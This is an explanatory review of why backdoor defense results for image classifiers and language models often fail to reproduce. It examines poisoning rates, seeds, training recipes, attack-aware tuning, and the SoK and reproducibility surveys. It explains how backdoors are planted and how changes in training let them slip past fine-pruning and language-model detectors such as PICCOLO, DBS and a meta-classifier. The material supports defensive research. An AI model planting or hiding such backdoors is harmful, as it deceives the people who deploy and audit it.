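# Hyperparameter sensitivity and reproducibility failures in backdoor defense papers

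## What a backdoor defense experiment has to specify

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker has trained into a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. An early example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a street-sign classifier that handles ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. Backdoor defenses are methods for finding or removing such behavior, and researchers have published well over a hundred of them since 2018. Many worked well in the papers that introduced them but did much worse when other researchers reran them with different settings, attacks, datasets or training procedures.

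A defense paper usually reports its results as a table of percentages. Each percentage depends on a dozen or so choices, not all of which the paper states, and changing just one can undo the result.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network, or downloads a trained one, and checks its accuracy on held-out data before accepting it. The attacker needs the model to do well on clean inputs, so that it passes this check, and to give the wrong answer when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues achieved both mainly by poisoning the training set.

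CIFAR-10, the dataset that defense papers use most, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The attacker pastes a small checkered square into some of the training images and changes their labels to one target class, such as "airplane". Training then proceeds as usual. The network learns to tell cats from trucks, but it also learns to classify images with the square as "airplane". The poisoning rate is M/N, where M is the number of altered training images and N is the total number of training images. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, M is 2,500.

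Because it changes labels, this is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person looking through the data finds no mislabeled pictures. Six attacks recur in the defense literature:

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image and changes the label.
- Blended mixes a second image faintly into the whole input and changes the label.
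- WaNet warps the image slightly and changes the label; the attacker also needs control of the training process.
- SIG adds a faint striped (sinusoidal) signal across the image and leaves the label alone.
- The label-consistent attack, LC for short, puts a patch on images of the target class after distorting them, so that the network leans on the patch. The labels stay correct.
- Narcissus is also clean-label, with a trigger that the attacker computes by optimization.

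### How researchers score a defense

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) sorts defenses by when they act. Before training, the defender can filter or clean the data. During training, the defender can change the procedure to keep the model from learning the backdoor. After training, the defender can inspect or repair the finished model. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, adds a stage in which the model is already in use and the defense screens incoming inputs.

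For a defense that repairs a model, two measures matter most. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor takes effect. Clean accuracy (CA) is the accuracy on unaltered test inputs. A good defense brings ASR down and leaves CA roughly where it was. (Defenses that only give a verdict, such as "this model has a backdoor", need other measures: how many backdoors they catch and how many false alarms they raise.)

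One example is NAD, the defense in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). It acts after training and assumes that the defender has a small set of clean images. NAD first trains a copy of the backdoored network a little further on those images (fine-tuning) to create a "teacher". It then fine-tunes the original network on the same images, using a loss with two terms. The first penalizes wrong classifications. The second, weighted by a number called β, penalizes differences between the two networks' attention maps, which record where in the image each network's internal activations are strong.

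Li and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a small image classifier, WRN-16-1, trained on CIFAR-10. They gave every defense the same 5% of the clean training data and compared NAD with plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning (which deletes less informative neurons and then fine-tunes), and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which picks a model from a path between two trained networks.

| Treatment of the BadNets model | ASR (%) | CA (%) | DER |
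| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 85.65 | 0.50 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.18 | 81.22 | 0.89 |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73 | 81.14 | 0.48 |
| MCR | 4.65 | 80.94 | 0.95 |
| NAD | 4.77 | 81.17 | 0.95 |

Before NAD, the trigger worked every time. Afterwards it worked on fewer than one triggered image in twenty, at a cost of about four and a half points of clean accuracy. The last column applies a combined score that Wu and colleagues use, the defense effectiveness rate:

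DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in CA) + 1) / 2

with both drops written as fractions. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. The score is convenient for ranking but can hide a ruined model. A defense that reduced this classifier to guessing among ten classes, with ASR and CA both at 10%, would score 0.57 and so rank above fine-pruning. ASR and CA belong side by side for that reason.

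### What stands behind one number

To reproduce the 4.77% in that table, another researcher would have to match the dataset, the network architecture, the attack and its trigger strength, the poisoning rate, the training recipe (such as optimizer, learning rate, number of epochs and augmentation), the seed, the clean data given to the defender, the defense's setting and the rule used to choose it. To reproduce the comparison with the other rows, they would also need the same implementations of the older defenses.

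An attack's strength depends on settings that its name does not specify, such as the patch size in BadNets, the mixing ratio in Blended and the amplitude in SIG. Wu and colleagues found that success rates vary strongly with such settings. The trigger's position also matters. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also reacted to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. The trigger can also differ between training and test time. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that the Narcissus trigger on CIFAR-10 shifts a pixel by at most 6% of its range in training and by up to 19% at test time.

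A poisoning rate can be a share of the whole training set or of one class, and the two percentages differ greatly for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter only target-class images. Those images make up 10% of CIFAR-10 but 1% of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. When Tajalli and colleagues ran clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 at 0.7% of the whole set, they altered 70% of the target class.

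These choices affect results even before any defense is applied. Tajalli and colleagues trained backdoored models under one protocol and varied the conditions. Poisoning rates below are shares of the whole training set. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ResNet18 is a convolutional image classifier, and ViT-Small is a transformer-based one.

| Attack | What changed | ASR with no defense (%) |
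| --- | --- | --- |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate, 5% or 0.3% | 99.8 or 94.8 |
| Narcissus at 0.3% | Dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Imagenette | 98.9, 33.1 or 13.6 |
| WaNet at 5%, CIFAR-10 | Architecture, ResNet18 or ViT-Small | 98.5 or 22.1 |
| WaNet at 5%, CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Seed only, five values | 63.6 to 99.8 |

A defense that leaves WaNet with an ASR of 20% has lowered it substantially on the ResNet18 but barely at all on the ViT-Small, where it was already close to 20%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the table omits the ASR before the defense.

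The last row of the table is the most awkward for defense papers, because those runs differ only by chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, usually several at once. In the experiments of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concern small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning language models, one seed controls which examples the attacker poisons, the initial weights and the order of the training data. With a single seed, ASR was 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples and 100% at 25. One run per point cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from a noisy gradual rise, and the paper then reports a finer sweep over several seeds. Wu and colleagues trace part of the fluctuation between repeated attacks to the random choice of which images to poison. In their tests, this choice mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

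In the tests by Tajalli and colleagues, however, the ASR of BadNets and Blended varied by less than half a point across the same five seeds, and changing the target class shifted ASR and CA by less than one point for every attack they tested, including WaNet. But a reader can't tell from a single-run table whether an attack is sensitive to the seed.

The amount of clean data given to the defender can determine how defenses rank. With 5% of the training set, NAD cut the average ASR over six attacks to 7.22%, while MCR cut it to 25.59%. Li and colleagues report that with 20%, both stopped nearly all of the attacks. NAD's advantage over MCR is therefore mostly limited to settings where clean data are scarce, which may well be the realistic case.

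### Four practices that make results hard to trust

A baseline is inconsistent when the older defense runs under conditions that differ from those in its own paper, or gets less care than the new defense. In the first table, fine-pruning appears to have done almost nothing, leaving ASR at 99.73%. Li and colleagues gave it the same clean data as NAD, so the comparison was fair in that respect. They suspect it failed because the last convolutional layer of WRN-16-1 has so few neurons that the same ones handle both the backdoor and ordinary inputs, and pruning cannot separate the two. If they are right, the 99.73% applies to fine-pruning on a narrow network, and other papers should not cite it as the method's general score.

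Attack-aware tuning means choosing a defense setting with information about the attack that a real defender would not have. Someone who downloads a suspect model and holds a few clean images can measure CA but not ASR, because they have no triggered images. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest ASR is therefore using information the defender lacks. Li and colleagues set β to a different value for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do. Wu and colleagues found that NAD loses much of its clean accuracy when β is large and fails to bring down the ASR of Blended when β is small. A reader cannot tell from the 4.77% alone how much of it depends on the choice of β.

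When a paper doesn't report its seeds and training recipe, other researchers have to guess them. A full recipe can fit in a few lines, as it does in Tajalli and colleagues' paper: stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005, 200 epochs, a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and batches of 100 images on CIFAR-10.

A test suite is too small if its attacks, datasets, architectures and poisoning rates cover too narrow a range to support the paper's claim. The choice of items matters as much as their number. In the runs by Wu and colleagues, most defenses removed BadNets easily but struggled with Blended, an equally old attack. Most also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on three smaller datasets. Evaluating a defense only against BadNets on CIFAR-10 is therefore an easy test.

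### Three ways for a result to fail

Other researchers sometimes cannot rerun a defense experiment. About one in five of the 183 defense papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed came without code. Wu and colleagues excluded some published methods from their benchmark because they had too many hyperparameters (numbers that the researcher sets by hand) or gave results that varied randomly even when the hyperparameters stayed the same. Abad and colleagues likewise tested only defenses with public code that runs. Large re-evaluations therefore cover the more reproducible part of the literature. They give no information about the rest, which is unlikely to be better.

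In other cases, the rerun works but gives a different number. Two groups could train WaNet on the same data at the same rate, make no mistakes, and report 63.6% and 99.8%. Whether such a gap counts against the first result depends on the normal spread between runs, which can't be measured from a single run. The spread can also be wide for defenses. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100, and found that ASR varied widely for more than half of the defenses, while CA stayed steady for most.

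A result can also be reproducible on every rerun and still not hold under new conditions. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defense that acts during training, relies on the network fitting poisoned images faster than clean ones, as happens under most attacks. Early in training, ABL sets aside the images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned, and later it trains the network to unlearn them. Wu and colleagues tested ABL against the LC attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images that ABL set aside were poisoned. At 5%, all 500 were clean, so the unlearning step had no poisoned images to unlearn.

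Suppose a paper had tested only the 10% condition. Its measurement would be correct. Anyone who repeated it at 10% should find the same thing, and more seeds, released code or a fuller recipe would only confirm it. The mistake, if the paper made one, would lie in the step from "low loss picks out the poisoned images at 10%" to "low loss picks out the poisoned images". The number stands and the claim shrinks. (For a clean-label attack, 10% is also an odd condition. One class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so if the rate refers to the whole training set, the attacker has altered every image of the target class.)

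Whether readers can trace a failure to a difference in settings depends on what the original paper reported. If that paper had omitted its poisoning rate, a second group that happened to use 5% would have reported that ABL does not reproduce, and neither group could have told from the text that their experiments differed.

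## What 183 published defense papers reported

The best evidence on what defense papers report about their experiments comes from the literature survey in *SoK*, which Abad and colleagues released in November 2025. (They also reran a number of defenses themselves, but that is a separate study within the same paper.)

### How Abad and colleagues built the survey

Abad and colleagues collected all the papers on backdoor defenses from nine top-ranked conferences from 2018 to 2025, four in computer security (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five in AI (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and CVPR). This gave 181 papers, 133 of them from the AI conferences. They added two papers from other venues, on fine-pruning and STRIP (a defense that screens inputs while the model is in use), because so many later authors use them as baselines.

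Only seven of the 181 papers appeared before 2021, and 135 appeared in 2023 or later, even though NeurIPS 2025 had not yet taken place.

They read each paper by hand and entered the following in a spreadsheet:

- the name of the defense, the conference and the year
- whether the authors released code
- the datasets, model architectures, attacks, poisoning rates and baselines
- whether the authors tested an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and tries to get around it
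- the metrics, including whether the authors measured performance with no attack present
- the stage at which the defense acts and the kind of data it works on
- what the defender knows, has access to and is able to do.

The method description lists no search terms and no second reader who checked the entries, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

### What a typical defense paper tests

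| Item | What Abad and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Code released | about 80% of papers |
| Datasets | usually three, rarely more than six |
| Model types | usually one to three |
| Attacks | usually one to five |
| Baseline defenses | usually five or six |
| ImageNet-1K among the datasets | about 20% |
| Adaptive attacker tested | about 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
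| Run time reported | about 5% |
| Stealthiness of the attack measured | 9 of 183 papers |

The counts of datasets, architectures and attacks don't show which combinations a paper tested. Testing every combination of three datasets, two architectures and five attacks would take 30 experiments at each poisoning rate. A paper that ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 and one attack on each of two other datasets would get the same entries in these rows as a paper that ran every combination.

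The papers also tend to use the same experimental settings. The most common dataset is CIFAR-10, the most common architecture family is ResNet, the most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, and the most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5%. About 5% of papers used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and about 10% used a rate of 20%. Clean-label attacks are rare. Because most papers cover similar conditions, a hundred more of the same kind would add little information about, say, clean-label attacks on a vision transformer.

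About four in five papers did not use ImageNet-1K, which is a much harder test than CIFAR-10 because it has a thousand classes and more than a million images. Some of those papers concern text or other non-image data, so the share of image defenses not tested at this scale is somewhat lower than 80%.

Omitting run time affects whether other researchers can repeat the work. A defense that takes minutes on CIFAR-10 may take days on ImageNet-1K, and if the paper doesn't report run time, other researchers learn this only after they start.

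### Does the 73% mean "only"?

Abad and colleagues make two incompatible claims about the datasets used. They write in the introduction that 73% of the defenses were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of small gray images of handwritten digits, but in the conclusion that 73% were evaluated *only* on those datasets. A paper that used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K would count toward the first figure but not the second.

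The survey's other counts are enough to answer the question, though checking the spreadsheet would be more direct. According to one footnote in the paper, the spreadsheet is in a repository. According to another, the code and additional results will be released after acceptance.

Abad and colleagues report that most defenses were tested on three datasets, but their conclusion says that 73% of papers used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. If 73% used at most two datasets, at most 27% could have used three or more. Three could not even be the most common number, because either the papers with one dataset or those with two would make up at least 36.5%. The "only" in the conclusion is a mistake unless they grouped related datasets in one count and not in the other.

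The weaker version isn't much of a criticism. CIFAR-10 is a sensible dataset to include, since it allows comparison with earlier work.

### Old attacks and old baselines

The newest of the five most used baselines is ABL, from 2021. Abad and colleagues list SIG as the newest of the five most used attacks and also date it to 2021. That date appears to be a mistake, because SIG is from 2019 and their citation for it is to a 2021 paper on detecting backdoors.

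Most of the surveyed papers are from 2023 or later, so these rankings suggest that authors keep comparing new defenses with old ones. But the rankings exaggerate this, because a defense from 2018 could serve as a baseline in nearly every surveyed paper, while one published at the end of 2023 could serve only in the 84 papers from 2024 and 2025. Old methods would lead the list even if all authors added the newest baselines as soon as they came out. Abad and colleagues separately report better evidence, that only a small fraction of papers test recent attacks, though they give no number.

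Defense papers can reasonably test old attacks, as the Blended results in Wu and colleagues' benchmark show. But testing only old attacks is risky because a new one may break an assumption that all the old ones satisfy.

### Missing accuracy figures

At AI conferences, about 65% of the papers reported ASR and about 48% reported CA. At security conferences, about 80% reported ASR and about 39% reported CA.

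Omitting clean accuracy is a serious gap for a defense that repairs a model, since a ruined model can also have a low ASR, but it may not matter for a defense that only gives a verdict. The percentages combine both kinds of defense. Abad and colleagues also complain that authors use inconsistent names for the same metric, so some papers may report clean accuracy under another label. The true share of repair papers without any accuracy figure is probably smaller than the reported percentages, but the published counts don't include it.

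Many papers omit the ASR before the defense, which matters for weak attacks such as WaNet on ViT-Small. Most also don't discuss how their defense affects a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues give no overall percentage for either omission. A defender who screens downloaded models will presumably meet clean ones far more often than backdoored ones, so damage to clean models would be a serious drawback.

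### What the survey did not count

The published list of recorded fields has no entry for the number of seeds or repeated runs, or for how the authors chose their defense settings.

Two fields come close to recording the second point. One records whether the defender knows the model's hyperparameters, which are separate from the defense's. The other records whether the defender has access to poisoned data. This is an assumption about what a defender would have in practice, and it doesn't show whether the researchers looked at the ASR when they picked a threshold or a learning rate.

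After reading the papers and working with the released code, Abad and colleagues write that authors found most settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unknown scenario. This is an informed impression rather than a count, so the survey doesn't show whether attack-aware tuning occurs in a tenth of the papers or in most of them. It also doesn't show how common single-seed results are.

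### Counts from machine learning security

The nearest substitute is *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a broader study of 744 machine learning papers that appeared at the same four security conferences between 2013 and 2022. To qualify, a paper had to train a model and report a metric for it. Two people reviewed each paper, and their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

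They first checked whether each paper described its hyperparameters and its training procedure.

| | Fully described | Partly described | Not described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperparameters | 312 (42%) | 165 (22%) | 267 (36%) |
| Training procedure | 410 (55%) | 166 (22%) | 168 (23%) |

More than a third of the papers gave no hyperparameters at all. A training procedure counted as partly described if, for example, the paper left out the number of epochs. It counted as fully described if the paper gave the values, even if the authors didn't explain how they chose them.

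Next, they tried to run the code, which they found for 298 of the 744 papers (40%). They spent at most an hour per paper on setup and debugging, trained models for at most ten hours, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. When a second reviewer found a workaround, they kept the better outcome.

Of the 298 repositories, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked arguments or outputs needed for a comparison, 4% gave different results, and 20% reproduced the claims. About 8% of all 744 papers had code that reproduced the published results under these rules.

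The 56% is the share of repositories that a stranger could not get working in an hour, not the share of results that were false. The usual causes were outdated software packages, missing files and poor instructions. Where the code produced results that could be compared with the paper's, about 59 repositories matched and 11 did not. (The counts for the four conferences each add up to one too many, so these numbers may be off by a few.) A match does not prove that a result is correct, because running the same code on the same data will reproduce any error in that code, as Olszewski and colleagues point out.

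At some security conferences, volunteer artifact evaluation committees check the code and data that authors choose to submit. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the share of papers with code from that year on (p = 0.068), although three years of data may be too little to detect a modest change. Code that had gone through the USENIX committee ran more often than code that had not, but careful authors may have been more likely to submit theirs. The committee's approval didn't guarantee that the code would work later. Olszewski and colleagues followed the submitted instructions for 19 papers from 2022 and could confirm the committee's badges for 15.

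More recent work has extended these checks to other conferences. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, describes a follow-up study of more than 2,000 papers at four applied security conferences. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026) covers 97 sets of code and data from the PETS and ACSAC conferences. All 97 had earned the highest badge, which means independent evaluators had used them to reproduce key claims. According to ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), the study still found significant room for improvement in how easily later researchers could reuse them.

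These figures probably don't apply well to backdoor defenses. Abad and colleagues counted only nine backdoor defense papers at the four security conferences up to 2022, so they can make up little more than 1% of the 744. Backdoor researchers also release code about twice as often, and most of them work with public datasets. In the broader study, 36% of the papers relied on data that their authors had collected and not released, a much less common obstacle for work on CIFAR-10. The failure rate for backdoor defense code could well be lower than 56%, but nobody appears to have measured it across the 183 papers.

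There is even less evidence about seeds. Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier review of 45 papers from 2015 to 2018, of which only 8% (about four papers) discussed how randomness affected their models. Most of the backdoor literature was published later. There appears to be no count from 2025 or 2026 of how many backdoor defense papers report seeds or tuning rules.

### What follows from a narrow test suite

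Narrow testing limits the claims a paper's results can support, as the ABL example showed, but it doesn't make broader claims false. A defense tested only on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 may also work on ImageNet-1K or a vision transformer.

Abad and colleagues conclude that current practice may substantially overestimate how well defenses work. The survey alone can't establish this, because counting the datasets used to test a defense doesn't show how well it would have worked on the ones left out. Finding that out requires running the defense on those datasets.

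The survey is more useful for choosing informative reruns. Another experiment with BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate would probably agree with earlier ones. A rerun on a transformer, on a dataset with many classes, with a clean-label attack, or at a poisoning rate below 1% would test conditions that most authors never tried. There is no such guide for seeds and tuning rules, so finding out what authors did requires reading each defense's paper and code.

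## Fine-pruning and language-model detectors tested on models trained one way

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed fine-pruning for the user described by Gu and colleagues, one who pays a third party for training and has some clean validation data. Their threat model gives the attacker control of the whole training procedure, including the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. But they tested only two networks for each of three attacks, an ordinary backdoored network and one they built to resist pruning.

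### How fine-pruning works

1. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is one output channel of the layer.)
2. The defender removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures CA after each removal.
3. The defender stops when CA falls below a limit chosen in advance.
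4. The defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The defense assumes that the neurons behind the backdoor are inactive on clean inputs. This is possible because the networks use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a neuron can be inactive for every ordinary face and active for a face with the trigger. Gu and colleagues had seen such neurons in their street-sign network, and Liu and colleagues saw them again in a face recognizer and a speech recognizer. In these networks, pruning first removes neurons that do nothing, then the backdoor neurons, and only then the neurons needed for ordinary inputs. Removing 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons made ASR collapse while CA stayed close to its starting value.

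Fine-tuning alone shouldn't remove a backdoor if its neurons are inactive on clean data, because training on clean data changes only the neurons that data activates. If the same neurons serve both the backdoor and ordinary inputs, pruning can't separate the two, but fine-tuning does change those neurons. Liu and colleagues tested this with the networks built to resist pruning, in which the backdoor and ordinary behavior share neurons.

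| Backdoored network | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, fine-tuning only (%) | ASR, fine-pruning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never reduced CA by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

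The ordinary speech network fits the argument well, since fine-tuning alone left more than half of the backdoor's effect and combining it with pruning removed nearly all of it. The argument doesn't explain the result for the ordinary face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely, which shouldn't happen if the backdoor sits in silent neurons. Pruning alone also reduced the backdoor's effect to 0%, so the face result isn't evidence that the combination was needed.

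Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations. They also concede that an attacker might supply weights from which fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor. They don't discuss whether an ordinary change to the training recipe could produce such weights.

### The sunglasses backdoor, trained again

In the face network, the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained the same attack again, varying the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, data preprocessing, optimizer and other settings. They found networks in which the neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to clean faces. Garg is also an author of the fine-pruning paper.

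They also put the sunglasses into two networks with three triggers each, the other two being lipstick and colored eyebrows. In one of these, all three triggers lead to the same target person. In the other, each has its own target. This gives four networks with the same trigger on the same face dataset:

| Network | CA before (%) | ASR of the sunglasses before (%) | ASR after fine-pruning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
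| Liu and colleagues | 97.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Veldanda and Garg, sunglasses only | 97.89 | 99.98 | 95.97 |
| Veldanda and Garg, three triggers, one target | 95.84 | 100 | 94.94 |
| Veldanda and Garg, three triggers, three targets | 95.93 | 100 | 0 |

The first two networks have nearly the same CA and ASR before the defense, but the defense removes the backdoor from one and leaves it almost intact in the other. Reporting CA and ASR, as defense papers normally do, is therefore no substitute for describing how the network was trained.

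The cause of the failure is not fully clear. Shared neurons explain why pruning misses the backdoor, but fine-pruning ends with fine-tuning, and in the original experiments fine-tuning removed the face backdoor even when neurons were shared. Something else must have differed, possibly the weights that the new recipe produced or the way Veldanda and Garg ran the fine-tuning step. They don't give their fine-tuning settings. They list the kinds of training settings they varied but not the values, and explain that they lacked the space to describe the attacks in detail. Another group therefore can't reproduce the failing network from the text.

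The experiment was also a search for counterexamples, so it shows that some recipes break the assumption but not how many do, and it doesn't isolate the setting responsible. How much this matters depends on who trains the model. An attacker who controls training can pick the recipe, so one bad recipe is enough to refute a general claim. If the attacker has only slipped altered examples into someone else's data, the victim picks the recipe, and the important number is the share of ordinary recipes that break fine-pruning, which these runs don't measure.

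Veldanda and Garg tested nine backdoored networks on four datasets. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate below 20% on only one of them, which had a clean-label attack on handwritten digits. Most of the nine differ from the 2018 networks in dataset, trigger and training recipe at once, so it is hard to tell how much the recipe alone mattered. Architecture may matter too, as Li and colleagues suspected of their narrow network.

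From these runs and from reading the earlier papers, Veldanda and Garg name three pitfalls:

- Authors test too few attack hyperparameters, or only one set. Fine-pruning is the example.
- Authors make restrictive assumptions about the trigger or its effect. STRIP, the input-screening defense, assumes that every triggered input ends up in the same class. On a network whose backdoor moves each digit to the next one up, STRIP let through 99.2% of triggered inputs.
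- Authors don't try adaptive attacks against assumptions they have stated openly. The detector ABS assumes that a single neuron can set off the backdoor by itself. It failed on a network where that assumption was false. Veldanda and Garg could test ABS on just this one network, because the released program ran only on CIFAR-10 and one architecture.

For the first pitfall, they advise authors to search for the attack hyperparameters that hurt the defense most, rather than just try a few more recipes, and then to search for the defense's best settings in response. This is a fair standard for a defense meant to face an attacker who controls training, though it multiplies the computation each experiment needs.

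### Why the recipe changes how a network learns a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied what makes a backdoor easy or hard to learn. They train a classifier with weights w by minimizing

L(clean data, w) + β · L(poisoned data, w) + λ · Ω(w)

Here L is the ordinary classification loss and Ω is a regularization penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The coefficient β (unrelated to the β in NAD) weights the poisoned examples, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully counted). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. A steep drop near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

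To learn a backdoor, a classifier has to add an exception to a rule that already works on clean data. Cinà and colleagues measured the weights of linear classifiers and found that they grew as the classifiers learned the exception. A large λ penalizes this growth heavily, so the classifier may keep misclassifying the poisoned examples until β is close to 1, whereas with a small λ it learns the exception while β is still low. An already flexible classifier can learn the backdoor without becoming more complex.

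This leads to the paper's main finding, a range of hyperparameters in which CA is high and the backdoor hardly works. The range shrinks if the trigger is larger or more visible. (One sentence places it among weakly regularized linear classifiers, which contradicts the paper's conclusions and is probably a slip.)

Cinà and colleagues saw the same tendency in neural networks, where they varied the number of epochs and the network size. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks on Imagenette, with poisoning rates measured as a share of the whole training set.

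| Network | Poisoning rate | ASR after 10 epochs (%) | ASR after 50 epochs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 41.6 | 52.6 |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 72.0 | 80.7 |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 94.4 | 95.1 |

The longer training added about ten points at the 5% rate but made almost no difference at 15%. The larger network added about thirty points at 5%. Someone who tested only at 15% could easily conclude that training length doesn't matter.

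Most of Cinà and colleagues' evidence comes from simpler cases, namely two-class problems with 1,500 training images and classifiers such as support vector machines. They didn't test fine-pruning or a detector. Their results support the claim that the training recipe determines how readily a model learns a backdoor. The recipe plausibly also determines whether the backdoor ends up in spare neurons or shared ones, but they didn't measure this.

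### Detectors for language models

The same question arises for defenses that only detect backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) took three detectors that do well on a standard benchmark and tested them on models trained in other ways.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, work by trigger inversion. They search for a piece of text that makes the model give a chosen label when added to clean inputs from other classes. Formally, for each possible target label they look for the text t that minimizes the average loss

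L(t) = E[ CrossEntropy(M(x ⊕ t), target label) ]

where M is the suspect model, x is a clean input and ⊕ means joining the two texts. The search follows the gradient through the model's embedding space, the numerical space in which it represents words. If the detector finds a text with a low loss and a high success rate, it reports a backdoor. PICCOLO searches over whole words and adds an analysis of how the model separates them. DBS adjusts the search as it runs so that the result lands close to real tokens.

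The third detector is a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are other models. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and summarized each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. They fitted a random forest to these summaries to tell the two halves apart. They took the recipes for the 100 models from the default values of TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition.

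On the 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9 of TrojAI, half of them backdoored, the detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | Correct on clean models (%) | Correct on backdoored models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
| Meta-classifier | 100 | 69 |

Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a mid-sized language model, using two datasets: SST-2 (movie reviews) and HSOL (forum posts labeled for hate speech). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual syntactic structure. They trained the models at default, lower and higher intensity, where intensity is how strongly the model fits the poisoned examples. CA stayed within two points of a clean model's in every case, and average ASR never fell below 74%.

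The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught, in the order less intensive / default / more intensive.

| Dataset and trigger | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta-classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSOL, word | 100 / 100 / 90 | 50 / 95 / 100 | 60 / 100 / 0 |
| HSOL, sentence | 55 / 90 / 33 | 35 / 45 / 13 | 95 / 100 / 0 |
| HSOL, syntax | 15 / 80 / 7 | 35 / 45 / 47 | 90 / 100 / 0 |
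| SST-2, word | 50 / 90 / 66 | 0 / 5 / 93 | 40 / 5 / 33 |
| SST-2, sentence | 30 / 65 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 85 / 100 / 33 |
| SST-2, syntax | 30 / 25 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 45 / 33 |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Less intensive training made detection harder in 12 of them, and more intensive training also made it harder in 12, with nine comparisons in common. The most extreme change is the meta-classifier's fall from 100% to 0%, which occurred with all three triggers on HSOL, though Yan and colleagues mention it only once.

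They traced the failures to specific assumptions. Trigger inversion relies on the loss at the true trigger being low enough to stand out. In one case study, that loss was about 0.6 after default training but about 5.0 after less intensive training, so a detector that found the trigger would probably not have recognized it. Trigger inversion also relies on the loss sloping down toward the trigger from some distance away, and most of that slope was missing after more intensive training. The meta-classifier relies on a suspect model's weights resembling those of the models it was trained on, and more intensive training moved the weights well outside the range of those models.

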